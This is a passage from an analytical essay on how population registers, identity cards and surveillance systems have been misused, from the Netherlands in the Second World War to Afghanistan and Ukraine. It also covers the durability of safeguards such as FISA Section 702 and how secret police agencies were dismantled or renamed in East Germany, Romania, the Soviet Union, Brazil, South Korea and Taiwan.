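The old register then helped the Germans keep track of the people on the new list. Clerks marked each Jewish person's card with a "J" and attached a clip so they could find it quickly. Because municipalities routinely recorded house moves, the addresses stayed current. In 1942 municipalities sent fresh lists to the German office in charge of deportations, which began that July. Most Jews either received a summons at their registered address or were taken from there by police.

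Counting people also exposed some who might have escaped. In 1941 nearly 18,900 Jews said they were married to non-Jews, and the Germans later exempted many such couples from deportation. Lentz's inspectorate thought the figure was too high, so the Germans demanded new declarations. By late November 1942 only about 9,500 people had made one. Tammes thinks thousands more might have qualified for exemption if nobody had compiled the statistics.

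### Lentz's card and the attacks on the registries

Shortly before the invasion, the Dutch government had rejected a compulsory identity card. The Germans ordered one in October 1940, and Lentz designed it with a photograph, a fingerprint and an ink pattern that vanished under a quartz lamp. Cards for Jews carried a large "J". From January 1942 everyone aged 15 or over had to carry a card at all times. The card was harder to forge than that of any other occupied country in Europe, according to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. Even so, Alice Cohn, a Jewish graphic artist who had fled Germany, altered cards by swapping photographs and changing details, and her work saved hundreds of people.

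Even a well-forged identity card could fail if the police compared it with the population register. So in March 1943 a resistance group that forged cards attacked the Amsterdam registry with explosives and fire. They destroyed only 15 percent of the data, according to Anne Frank House's *The resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. But the archive was unusable for a long time, and officials in touch with the resistance used the disorder to add false entries. Somebody betrayed the attackers, and the Germans shot twelve men that July.

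In April 1944 six British aircraft destroyed the building in The Hague where the inspectorate kept a central record of every identity card. Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers* recounts that the raid killed 59 employees, including some who had secretly been sabotaging the checks. Hiding people and forging cards became much easier afterwards, but by then the deportations had been going on for 21 months and most of the victims were already dead.

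In 1946, the Dutch government ordered municipalities to hand over the cards marked "J" for destruction. But many still had copies of the lists they had made for the Germans. Historians later used those copies to work out who had survived.

### How much did the register matter?

A far smaller share of Jews survived in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. The survival rates below come from *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006), and the estimates of police involvement come from *The Netherlands* (Griffioen and Zeller).

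| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share who survived | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Main authority | German civilian administration with strong SS influence | German army | German army in the north, French Vichy government in the south |
| Share of deported Jews whom local police had arrested | One in four | One in six | Two in three |

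Seltzer and Anderson think the Dutch register and identity cards played an important role in the deaths of Jews in the Netherlands. They note that Jewish refugees there died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest this was because many refugees avoided registering. Croes found little support for that explanation. Hardly anyone is known to have refused to register, and outside Amsterdam, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch ones. In Amsterdam, some German Jews held posts on the Jewish Council, which may have helped them protect others.

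Croes also objects that survival rates within the Netherlands ranged from 12 percent in Winschoten to 67 percent in Zeist, although every municipality registered its Jews in the same way. Survival was highest of any province in Zeeland, where officials began making lists as early as June 1940. He concludes that registration can't explain the low national rate, and puts more weight on how fiercely the German security police and their Dutch helpers hunted people in hiding.

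These local differences show that registration didn't doom everyone, but they don't rule out that it increased deaths. Every Dutch municipality had registration, so we can't compare deaths with and without it. Registration could have raised the death toll in all of them without explaining why the toll was higher in some than in others.

Tammes compared 21 countries and areas that the Nazis occupied or that collaborated with them, and found no statistically significant link between registration of Jews and the share killed. If anything, the share was higher where there was less registration. Denmark had no register of Jews, and over 90 percent survived. But in three other areas without one, the Germans and their helpers killed at least 90 percent.

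Much of the killing in eastern Europe didn't require a register, because mobile squads shot people in or near their home towns, and local police and residents often pointed out who was Jewish. The killing in the Netherlands was different, so the eastern cases are weak evidence of how many Dutch Jews could have avoided arrest if the police had not had their addresses. Tammes himself writes that the high Dutch death rate seems partly due to registration, because the marked cards made people easy to trace.

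Belgium is a closer comparison. It had a separate register of Jews, and Antwerp temporarily hired 40 extra staff to keep its part up to date. About 65 percent of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with 37 percent in Brussels, where the police were more reluctant to help with arrests. Griffioen and Zeller also attribute much of the difference between countries to policing. In the Netherlands, the German police had almost complete control of the deportations. They gave out tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, which led many people to think they were safe, and later withdrew them. In Belgium, violent raids quickly drove Jews into hiding. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only in 1943, after the Germans had rounded up most of the victims.

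Some historians add that the Netherlands had few forests to hide in and no friendly border. But Griffioen and Zeller point out that at least 200,000 Dutch men later managed to hide from forced labour. The evidence suggests that the register helped a police force that had many other advantages, but nobody can say how many more people would have survived without the register.

### Census counts in the United States

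In the United States, the safeguards failed without any change of government. The Census Bureau published its first special figures on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It then gave the army population counts for small districts and maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior expert to San Francisco to help. The government removed about 120,000 people from their homes and held them in camps.

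The maps contained no names. Seltzer and Anderson use "mesodata" for statistics so local that officials can act on them without knowing who anyone is. A soldier who knew that eleven Japanese Americans lived on a block could knock on doors until he found them. Confidentiality laws usually protect individual records, so they may not cover such counts.

In March 1942 Congress also removed much of the protection for individual records by passing the Second War Powers Act. For decades the bureau denied giving out names, and Seltzer and Anderson had no definite proof that it had. In 2007 they reported finding documents showing that the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in August 1943. The internment would probably have gone ahead without the census, but the bureau made it easier to carry out.

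### Identity cards in Rwanda

Belgium's colonial government in Rwanda registered everyone as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa in the 1930s, which hardened categories that had been fairly loose. The colonial government favoured the Tutsi at first, then switched its support to the Hutu in 1959. The register and identity cards remained in use after that switch and after independence in 1962. Local offices were still sending lists of residents by ethnicity to the capital when the genocide began in April 1994.

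At roadblocks, militiamen demanded identity cards and killed people whose cards listed them as Tutsi. They and their allies murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. Seltzer and Anderson say that organizers also used information from the register to plan the killing, but that researchers had not yet established its role in detail. Many killers knew their victims personally, so the cards probably mattered most for people who had fled to places where nobody knew them. Militiamen also sometimes killed Hutu whom they took for Tutsi, regardless of the ethnicity on their cards.

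### Afghanistan and Ukraine

Foreign governments paid for many of the identity systems that the Taliban took over in August 2021. One of them, a payroll system for the army and police, used biometrics such as fingerprints and iris scans to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who didn't exist. It held about half a million records, MIT Technology Review reported that month. Each had at least 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of elders who had vouched for the recruit.

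The United Nations mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 unlawful killings of former officials and members of the security forces between the Taliban takeover and June 2023. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban had used the old government's employment records to find people to arrest and execute. The evidence that they used biometric data is weaker. Human Rights Watch said in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled the biometric systems and might already have used them in some cases. In 2016 local officials claimed that Taliban fighters in Kunduz had used a fingerprint reader to pick out soldiers among bus passengers. There is little public evidence of large-scale biometric searches, although many Afghans have good reason to fear them.

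The US military kept its main biometric database in the United States, out of the Taliban's reach. But its portable scanners could hold copies of the data, and the Taliban captured some of them. In 2022 German security researchers bought an old scanner on eBay for $68. It contained the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

In occupied Ukraine, Russian forces have made many records of their own. At "filtration" points they photographed and fingerprinted people and searched their phones. Residents of some towns also said soldiers arrived with lists of veterans, officials and activists. It is often unclear whether the names came from captured registers, stolen data or informers.

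A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed the government to store data abroad, and officials then copied important registries to foreign servers. These backups protected the state against losing its records, but they couldn't stop Russia from using any copies it obtained. An enemy can also attack registries remotely. In December 2024, a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia knocked dozens of its state registries offline, some for weeks.

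### What registers are good for

Governments also use registers to pay pensions, allocate seats in parliament and control epidemics. Without one, people may struggle to prove that they can vote or that a house belongs to them. Seltzer and Anderson note that some minority groups strongly support detailed questions about race or ethnicity, because the answers help expose discrimination. Prosecutors have also used population data as evidence of atrocities.

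People aren't necessarily safer in a state without registers. In the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, the Germans and their helpers murdered more than two million Jews, most of them in mass shootings and often without registering them first. Abolishing registers would therefore give up their considerable benefits for uncertain protection. There is a stronger case for keeping registers but leaving out information that the government doesn't need.

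### What a new ruler would inherit

In each of these cases, much of the harm came from a single field in the records, which listed a person's religion, ancestry, ethnicity or employer. That field became dangerous when officials could combine it with an address or a card that people had to show. The Dutch removed religion from their register after the war, but it is hard to know in advance which fields to leave out, because persecutors have also singled out people for living in cities or being able to read.

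Officials may have very little time to destroy records once the danger is obvious. The Dutch army surrendered after five days of fighting, and Kabul fell nine days after the Taliban took their first provincial capital. Rwanda's government had promised in a 1993 peace agreement to remove ethnicity from official documents, but the genocide began before it did so. Destroying records too early can also do harm, because governments need them to pay soldiers and doctors need them to treat patients.

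Prompt action has sometimes kept records from an occupier. In September 1943 leaders of Denmark's Jewish community moved their papers into state archives, nine days before German soldiers raided the community's offices. In Athens the Italians destroyed their lists of Jews as they withdrew, and a rabbi refused to give the Germans a new one. The Germans then ordered Jews to register in person, and deportations from the city began in March 1944. Destroying the lists gave Jews in Athens more time, but this helped only those who could use it to hide or escape.

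Biometric records are harder to escape than paper ones. Alice Cohn could give someone a new identity by changing the photograph on a card, but that wouldn't fool an officer who scanned the person's finger and searched a database. A government can issue a new card or number after a leak, but nobody can get new fingerprints, and it is difficult to change a face enough to defeat recognition software. A record made in childhood might still identify somebody in old age, under a government that didn't exist when it was made.

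Bostrom's system could delete most of its video fairly quickly, since it is meant to stop attacks that people are preparing now. But to identify suspects it would probably need a lasting record of everyone's face or some other biometric. A new ruler could also stop the deletions. A few weeks of video would then show who prayed, who met whom and where people slept, so unlike the Germans in 1941, the ruler wouldn't have to ask anyone to fill in a form.

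One partial remedy is to store the information that links names to records in another country. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey whose organizers put names and answers in separate files and kept the file linking them abroad, where domestic courts couldn't demand it. This could also work against an occupier, provided the foreign country remained independent. A surveillance system run by one authority for the whole world would have no foreign country in which to keep the file.

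## Could safeguards hold for as long as they would be needed?

Keeping records in a foreign country is one way to stop a later government from misusing them, and the designers of a ubiquitous surveillance system could combine it with many others. But the safeguards would have to last as long as the system, which could be a very long time if its purpose is to protect against inventions nobody has thought of yet.

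| Kind | Safeguard | How it limits the watchers | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | Warrant | Investigators must convince a judge before they search | Exceptions, or a judge who hears only one side |
| Legal | Narrow purpose | Officials may use the data only for listed aims | A new law, or a generous reading of the old one |
| Legal | Expiry date | The power ends unless legislators vote to keep it | Routine renewal |
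| Institutional | Courts and inspectors | Outsiders examine secret files and report abuses | Dismissal, or agencies that keep poor records |
| Institutional | Separate key-holders | Several bodies must agree before anyone can search | Collusion, or one ruler who appoints them all |
| Technical | Encryption | People without the key can't read the data | Theft of the key, or an order to hand it over |
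| Technical | Redaction | Software removes details that the viewer doesn't need | Somebody keeps the original |

Legal safeguards work only if officials obey them or someone else forces them to. Technical safeguards are meant to make disobedience impossible, but a government can still order engineers to change the software.

### A secret court and the FBI

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has left an unusually detailed public record of safeguards under strain. Congress passed FISA in 1978 after revelations that intelligence agencies had spied on political activists. It added Section 702 in 2008 to let agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a warrant for each target. The agencies also get Americans' messages to and from those foreigners, and can search the stored data for an American's name or email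 address.

A secret court reviews the programme's rules once a year and has rarely refused the government anything. The Department of Justice (1997) reported that the court granted all 839 applications for individual surveillance and search orders in 1996. In 2002 the court approved 1,226 of 1,228 and modified the other two, and the department appealed against both changes (Department of Justice, 2003).

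Those figures predate Section 702. They probably make the court look more compliant than it is, because government lawyers can fix or drop a weak application before a judge rules on it. The court has often made the government amend its Section 702 rules, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Since 2024, an independent lawyer has had to take part in the court's yearly review.

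In an April 2022 opinion, the court found that the FBI had misused the Section 702 database 278,000 times, McBrien (2023) reported. Agents had searched it for crime victims, people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The judge called the FBI's failures "persistent and widespread" but approved its revised rules, according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023).

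The judge had little choice but to give approval, because refusing could have shut down a programme that, in 2025, contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. A judge asked to switch off Bostrom's Panopticon would be under much greater pressure, since the government would say that civilization depended on it.

The FBI did improve its handling of Section 702 searches. Until summer 2021, its search system included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. After the FBI reversed that default, searches for Americans fell from 3.2 million in the first half of the year to 223,000 in the second, though a few very large searches by one user made up most of the first figure. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search before it was run and the Justice Department to audit it afterwards. The FBI used 119,383 search terms for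 Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Auditors found that 98.66 percent of searches in the law's first year followed the rules.

That would be about 100 improper searches a year at the 2025 level. At the same rate, officers handling 8 million alarms a year in a global system would break the rules about 107,000 times a year.

The official figures also omit some searches. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that could pull up Americans' communications without anyone counting the searches. The FBI later switched the tool off. The oversight board's staff think it did little harm to privacy, because its results would mostly have overlapped with an earlier, broader search. But the government lacked the records to check whether the searches had been lawful.

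Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reported that the court approved the programme for another year on March 17, 2026, but objected to filtering tools at several agencies. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) wrote in a letter to colleagues that the court's opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The public can't judge for itself because the opinion is still secret. Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reported that the legal deadline for releasing it passed in September. The privacy group EPIC sued for a copy on November 24.

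### What happened when the law expired

If a power has an expiry clause, its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would need a majority to repeal it. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years, to April 20, 2026.

That April, Republican leaders in the House of Representatives failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). Congress extended the law for ten days. The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, but ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) warned that the bill could run into trouble in the Senate. It did, and Congress instead passed a second extension, to June 12, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported. Congress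 did not extend the law again, and it expired.

One reason was that Democrats lost trust in the people who would use the power. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to temporarily lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a collapse in Democratic support for the law after that choice.

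However, the surveillance didn't stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders issued before the expiry remain valid until March 17, 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). Two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. By November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to revive the law before the newly elected Congress took over.

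So the expiry clause ended the legal power on the fourth occasion, after 18 years, and the collection can continue for another nine months. Other temporary powers have been about as durable. The Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 of its surveillance provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took its place in 2001. But most of Britain's temporary pandemic powers did end after about two years.

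These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't give a general success rate. But they suggest that expiry dates work better when everyone can see that the emergency is over, which could never happen with the danger from unknown inventions.

### An oversight board without members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose 2014 report found little benefit in collecting telephone records in bulk, has five seats and needs three members to make formal decisions. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the three members whom Democrats had selected, which left the board with one member.

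Two of the dismissed members sued. The law creating the board doesn't specify whether a president needs a reason to remove a member, and the government argued that he doesn't. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal because the board couldn't do its job if the president could remove members at will. An appeals court then suspended the ruling while it considered the case. The board's April 2026 report still listed only one member, and according to a footnote, no quorum of the board had approved it.

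The staff kept working, and their report contains most of the figures on FBI searches given above. It calls Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and says its privacy protections are robust. That may well be right, but readers have less reason to trust a favourable review from a watchdog after the president has dismissed most of its members.

### Structured transparency

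Bostrom hopes to rely less on officials' good behaviour. His idea of requiring several parties' permission is part of what he calls "structured transparency". Each decision-maker would also see only what they needed for their task, with software hiding the rest. He sees no fundamental reason why such a system couldn't both catch plotters and resist misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

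Parts of the idea already exist. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives reveals whether a bag contains a bomb but nothing about the owner's books or medicines. Cryptographers can also split a key among several people, for example so that any three of five can use it. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, so three people can work out the key. Two people learn nothing about the key because every possible value remains equally likely.

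Requiring more key-holders to agree makes corrupt use less likely but makes the system more likely to fail in an emergency. If each of the five key-holders independently has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that at least three are. Requiring all five to agree would make corrupt use almost impossible, but if each also independently had a 5 percent chance of being unreachable or unwilling in a real emergency, the system would fail to respond in about 23 percent of emergencies.

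Encryption offers only limited protection against misuse. It can keep outsiders from seeing the video that Bostrom's tags upload, but the software that looks for plots has to analyse what the video shows, and whoever controls that software can make it look for something else. This is much less of a problem with the sniffer dog, which only has to recognize explosives. Deciding in advance which details to hide would also be hard in a system meant to catch unforeseen attacks.

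Intruders can also switch on surveillance equipment that has been left on standby. In 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. The network's Ericsson equipment contained wiretapping functions that Vodafone had not asked for and wasn't using. The intruders activated them, and Vodafone didn't have the companion software that would have shown the taps. Investigators have never established for certain who did it.

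### The phone apps of 2020

The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google released in May 2020 shows that a technical safeguard can work when the task is narrow. Each phone broadcast random codes by Bluetooth and changed them every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for about two weeks. People who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their codes. Other phones downloaded those keys and checked for matches on the device. No central database recorded who had met whom, so police had no equivalent of Singapore's TraceTogether data to request.

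The system was still useful. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales, which about 28 percent of the population used regularly, had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of 2020.

The design also held up against pressure from governments. France asked Apple to relax its Bluetooth restrictions so that a centralized French app would work better, and Apple refused. In April 2021 the British government wanted an update that would let users who tested positive upload a list of places they had visited. Apple and Google blocked it because their terms prohibited collecting location data. These refusals protected privacy, but they also meant that two unelected companies had overruled governments on public health. Researchers also found in 2021 that Android phones were writing some of the supposedly private data to logs that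 other pre-installed apps could read, and Google had to fix it.

Still, the apps only had to detect whether two phones had been close to each other for long enough, and they only needed to work for two or three years.

### The arithmetic of duration

Even a very reliable safeguard will probably fail if it has to last long enough. A safeguard's hazard rate is the chance that it fails in a given year if it hasn't failed before. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of at least one failure within t years is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>.

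| Yearly chance of failure | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To have a 99 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, a safeguard would need a yearly chance of failing of about one in 100,000. Human institutions generally don't come close to that. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that constitutions since 1789 had a life expectancy of about 19 years, which implies a yearly chance of failing of roughly 4 or 5 percent. Countries often replace a constitution without losing their freedoms, so the protections themselves fail less often than this.

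Several safeguards can protect a surveillance system much better than one. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and someone can take control only if all three fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the risk is one in a million per year and 0.1 percent over a thousand years.

That depends on somebody repairing each broken lock within the year. If nobody does, each lock has a 63 percent chance of failing within a century, and there is about a 25 percent chance that all three will have failed by then.

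The 0.1 percent risk over a thousand years also depends on the locks failing independently. If an event that breaks all three at once, such as a coup, has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the thousand-year risk rises to 63 percent, and adding ten more locks would hardly reduce it.

Real safeguards share many causes of failure. A government with a secure majority can change the law, appoint friendly judges and order engineers to rewrite the software. In the United States, the administration that dismissed the board members was also responsible for releasing the court's opinion on Section 702. This was far from a complete failure, because the courts and Congress could still resist the administration, and Congress let the law expire. But a safeguard adds much less protection if the same people can disable it along with the others.

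### Reasons to expect better

Defenders of surveillance can point out that free countries already live with institutions powerful enough to destroy them. Amodei thinks modern democracies have largely succeeded in balancing the state's power against liberty, using legal safeguards built up over centuries. His examples include FISA, the constitutional protection of free speech, and the law that limits the army's role in policing. But he warns that AI could let someone get around all these safeguards very quickly.

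The US Army has never overthrown the federal government since the constitution took effect in 1789. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of going 237 years without a failure would be only about 9 percent, so the true rate was probably lower. A rate of 0.1 percent would fit the record well, and so would a much smaller one. As far as anyone knows, nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon without authority in the 81 years since 1945, but the chance of that would be 44 percent even with a hazard rate of 1 percent.

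The American army is also a favourable example. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count more than 450 coup attempts around the world since 1950, about half of them successful. A global surveillance system would be harder to restrain than an army in one respect, because everyone notices tanks outside parliament, whereas the FBI's filtering tool went unnoticed for a time even by its official overseers.

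The best objection to this arithmetic is that people repair safeguards. FISA was a repair, and so were the limits on FBI searches that followed the 278,000 violations. If a safeguard fails in 1 percent of years but people fix nine out of ten failures before the damage becomes permanent, the annual risk of permanent damage is only 0.1 percent. That risk might also fall as people learn from earlier failures. But these repairs depended on judges, legislators and reporters who could find out what had gone wrong and act on it without fear. Anyone who captured a ubiquitous surveillance system could use it to stop such people, and AI might make that control permanent.

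Surveillance might be needed only until there is affordable protection against the threat. If vaccines and air filters made engineered pandemics manageable within 30 years, safeguards with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year would have only a 3 percent chance of failing over that period. If the annual chance were 1 percent, the total would be 26 percent.

Protection against some inventions may never arrive. Bostrom suspects this is true of nuclear weapons, and says such an invention would leave the world permanently vulnerable unless people lost the ability to make it. If surveillance is meant to protect against every future invention that could devastate civilization, there is no obvious date for ending it. Even if the need did pass, the people running the system would have to agree to give it up.

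## Have surveillance states been dismantled without the regime collapsing?

Several governments have given up surveillance powers without being overthrown. Nearly all were democracies, or dictatorships that were becoming democracies. It is much harder to find a totalitarian regime that dismantled its own political police while firmly in control.

A government can do one of four things with a disgraced agency: abolish it without handing its work to a successor, only rename it, cut its staff or tighten its rules, or leave it intact for new rulers to use. Governments tend to describe any change as a fresh start. It helps to look at the staff, the files and the legal powers separately, because a government can open an agency's files and still keep its officers.

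### East Germany

East Germany's government first tried renaming the Stasi. On November 17, 1989, eight days after the Berlin Wall opened, the new prime minister, Hans Modrow, turned it into the Office for National Security and put one of the old minister's deputies in charge. *Stasi raus*, a collection of Stasi documents from Germany's federal archives, shows how little changed at first. The Dresden office reported that 80 to 85 percent of its informers were willing to carry on. It had placed 80 to 100 of them in the new opposition groups, some in leading positions.

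Stasi staff were also destroying evidence. The department for passport control and tourism listed about 37 tonnes of material for destruction, and nobody knows how much the whole agency burned, shredded or pulped. On December 4 a women's group in Erfurt led protesters into the local office to stop this. Others did the same in Suhl, Rostock and Leipzig that day, and soon in every district. Prosecutors sealed cabinets and archive rooms, and citizens stood guard. Stasi employees did not resist violently, according to Stasi Mediathek.

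In mid-December the government agreed to dissolve the renamed agency but planned a much smaller successor. It dropped that plan in January, and on January 15 protesters occupied the Berlin headquarters, which had stayed in operation until then.

Even the dissolution depended on insiders. Stasi Mediathek's *Beschluss über weitere Maßnahmen zur Auflösung des ehemaligen Amtes für Nationale Sicherheit* notes that Günter Eichhorn, who headed the committee in charge, had been a Stasi informer for several years, though this was not publicly known at the time. The committee also used former Stasi officers. A speaker in the East German parliament, the Volkskammer (1990), defended this by saying nobody could dissolve a secret service without people who knew how it worked.

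About 111 kilometres of Stasi files survived. DW reported that some activists feared West German intelligence would read them before the victims could. Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* describes the compromise in the Stasi Records Act, which took effect on December 29, 1991. The Act let people see what the Stasi had collected about them, with other people's personal details blacked out.

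The Stasi is the clearest case of abolition, since it lost its staff, its powers and control of its files. But the regime had already begun to collapse. The ruling party lost its constitutional right to lead on December 1, and its leadership resigned on December 3, the day before the Erfurt occupation.

After the Stasi ended and Germany reunified, West Germany's agencies took over domestic intelligence in the east. In November 2026, Germany gave its intelligence services more powers against espionage, terrorism and sabotage (Pejakovic (2026), in *Deutsche Geheimdienste erhalten mehr Befugnisse*). These agencies work under courts and an elected parliament, so they are not a revival of the Stasi.

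### Romania and the Soviet Union

Romania's new rulers disbanded the Securitate, the communist secret police, on December 30, 1989, five days after soldiers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. They created a successor, the Romanian Intelligence Service, less than three months later.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many Securitate officers joined its successor agency. *Information on ranks and training in the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI)* quotes the SRI's head as saying in January 1994 that they made up 17 or 18 percent of the service. Two months later, according to a profile published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he said that only a third of about 15,000 Securitate officers had received job offers. If all 5,000 had accepted and stayed, the SRI would have needed a staff of nearly 29,000 for both figures to be right. PRI (2017) estimated that former Securitate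 officers still made up at least a third of the service. That seems high, since an officer aged 30 in 1989 would have been 58 by then.

PRI attributes the continuity to Ceaușescu's suppression of dissent, which left no opposition ready to govern, so second-rank communists took over. They had little reason to open the files. Wilson Center's *Inside the Securitate Archives* describes an archive scattered among several agencies, with a large part closed to the public. *Scientific Exorcisms?* (Bottoni, 2020) recounts that a council created in 1999 to manage the files received them only after long delays, and that in 2008 the constitutional court limited the council's power to expose former collaborators.

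The Soviet KGB lost its political protection in August 1991, when a coup its chief had helped lead failed. Over the following months the government split it into agencies for foreign intelligence, domestic security, communications and border control. Most officers kept doing similar work, and most of the files stayed closed. In December 1993 President Boris Yeltsin declared the domestic agency unreformable and replaced it, but the new agency kept much of the old staff. The new agency became the Federal Security Service (FSB) in 1995. Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, led the FSB from 1998 to 1999. In 2003, as president, he returned the border guards and part of the communications agency to it.

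So political police can outlast the regime they served. East Germany's did not, partly because citizens reached the files before the old staff could destroy or hide them all, and partly because West Germany could staff a replacement government with its own officials.

### Brazil

Brazil's National Information Service (SNI), which the military dictatorship set up in 1964, outlived the regime. Two of its heads became president. It didn't have to tell Congress anything about its staff or operations. General Golbery, who had designed it, later called it a "monster".

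The civilian who became president in 1985 left the SNI intact under another general. *Brazil's New Intelligence System* (Cepik and Antunes, 2003) reports that the SNI went on monitoring strikes, counting more than 5,000, and infiltrated a national meeting of the opposition Workers' Party. It also compiled reports on journalists' conversations with members of Congress, according to Congresso em Foco.

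During the 1989 election campaign, Fernando Collor promised to abolish the SNI, and he did so when he took office in March 1990. But the intelligence department that replaced it began with the same size and resources and kept some of its methods. The army, navy and air force kept their own intelligence services. A Brazilian admiral said that a navy agent carrying the movement's flag would sometimes turn up at a demonstration by landless farm workers.

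Cepik and Antunes discuss two political scientists who disagree about how much power civilians had gained. Jorge Zaverucha thinks politicians left the military's privileges alone because they feared a coup. Wendy Hunter thinks elections gradually weakened the military, because politicians could win more votes by spending on social programmes. Later history gives both some support. The civilian department lost staff and money during the 1990s, as Hunter's argument would predict, but military intelligence remained strong, which fits Zaverucha's view.

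In 1999 Brazil's Congress created a civilian intelligence agency, ABIN. Its first director lost his job within a year after complaints of illegal wiretapping. He had also promoted a former official of the SNI, the dictatorship's intelligence service, who was accused of torture. *Intelligence and Security Services in Brazil* (Cepik, 2021) found that the wider intelligence system grew from 22 member agencies in 2002 to 42 in 2020, while oversight lagged. In 2020 a justice ministry unit reportedly compiled a secret dossier on 579 police officers and other officials whom it linked to an antifascist movement. The Supreme Court ordered the ministry to stop, a restraint no court had been able to impose on the SNI under the dictatorship.

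### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's dictators relied on the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, which kidnapped the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung in 1973. The government renamed the agency in 1981 but changed little else about it. Mass protests forced a free presidential election in 1987, but the ruling party's candidate won and kept the agency. Parliament placed real limits on it in 1994, under a new civilian president, by banning it from politics, setting up a committee to oversee it and removing some of its powers to investigate political offences. Parliament restored those powers in December 1996.

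Kim became president in 1998 and gave the agency its present name, the National Intelligence Service. Its agents secretly posted online comments to influence the 2012 presidential election, and its former director went to prison for it. In 2024 its power to investigate suspected communist spies passed to the police.

Dissolving an intelligence agency may achieve little, as South Korea's experience shows. In 2018 President Moon Jae-in dissolved a military command that had spied on civilians and replaced it with a smaller one. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, he tried to use the successor to arrest politicians. Parliament voted the declaration down within hours.

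Taiwan went further without a change of ruling party. The Taiwan Garrison Command had enforced martial law since 1949 by censoring mail, banning books and arresting dissidents. President Chiang Ching-kuo, who had once run the secret police, tolerated a new opposition party in 1986 and ended martial law in 1987. The government abolished the Garrison Command in 1992, although other intelligence agencies continued and a law to open political files came only in 2019. The ruling party won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and held the presidency until 2000. Rulers can therefore give up a political police force without immediately losing power.

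### Reform in established democracies

In 1971 eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. The files led reporters to COINTELPRO, a secret FBI campaign to disrupt political groups. After further revelations about the CIA, the US Senate set up an investigative committee in 1975 under Senator Frank Church. It found that the CIA had opened over 200,000 letters and that telegraph companies had been giving the National Security Agency copies of private telegrams for 30 years. Church warned that if a dictator took over the country, the government's surveillance technology could make tyranny total and "there would be no way to fight back".

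The agencies survived, but with less freedom. Congress created permanent oversight committees and passed FISA in 1978. Under new rules from the attorney general, the FBI's domestic security investigations fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to several hundred by late 1976. The limits lasted until October 2001, when President George W. Bush secretly authorized wiretapping without the warrants FISA required. Congress legalized much of this through Section 702 and later tightened the law again, for example by ending bulk collection of telephone records.

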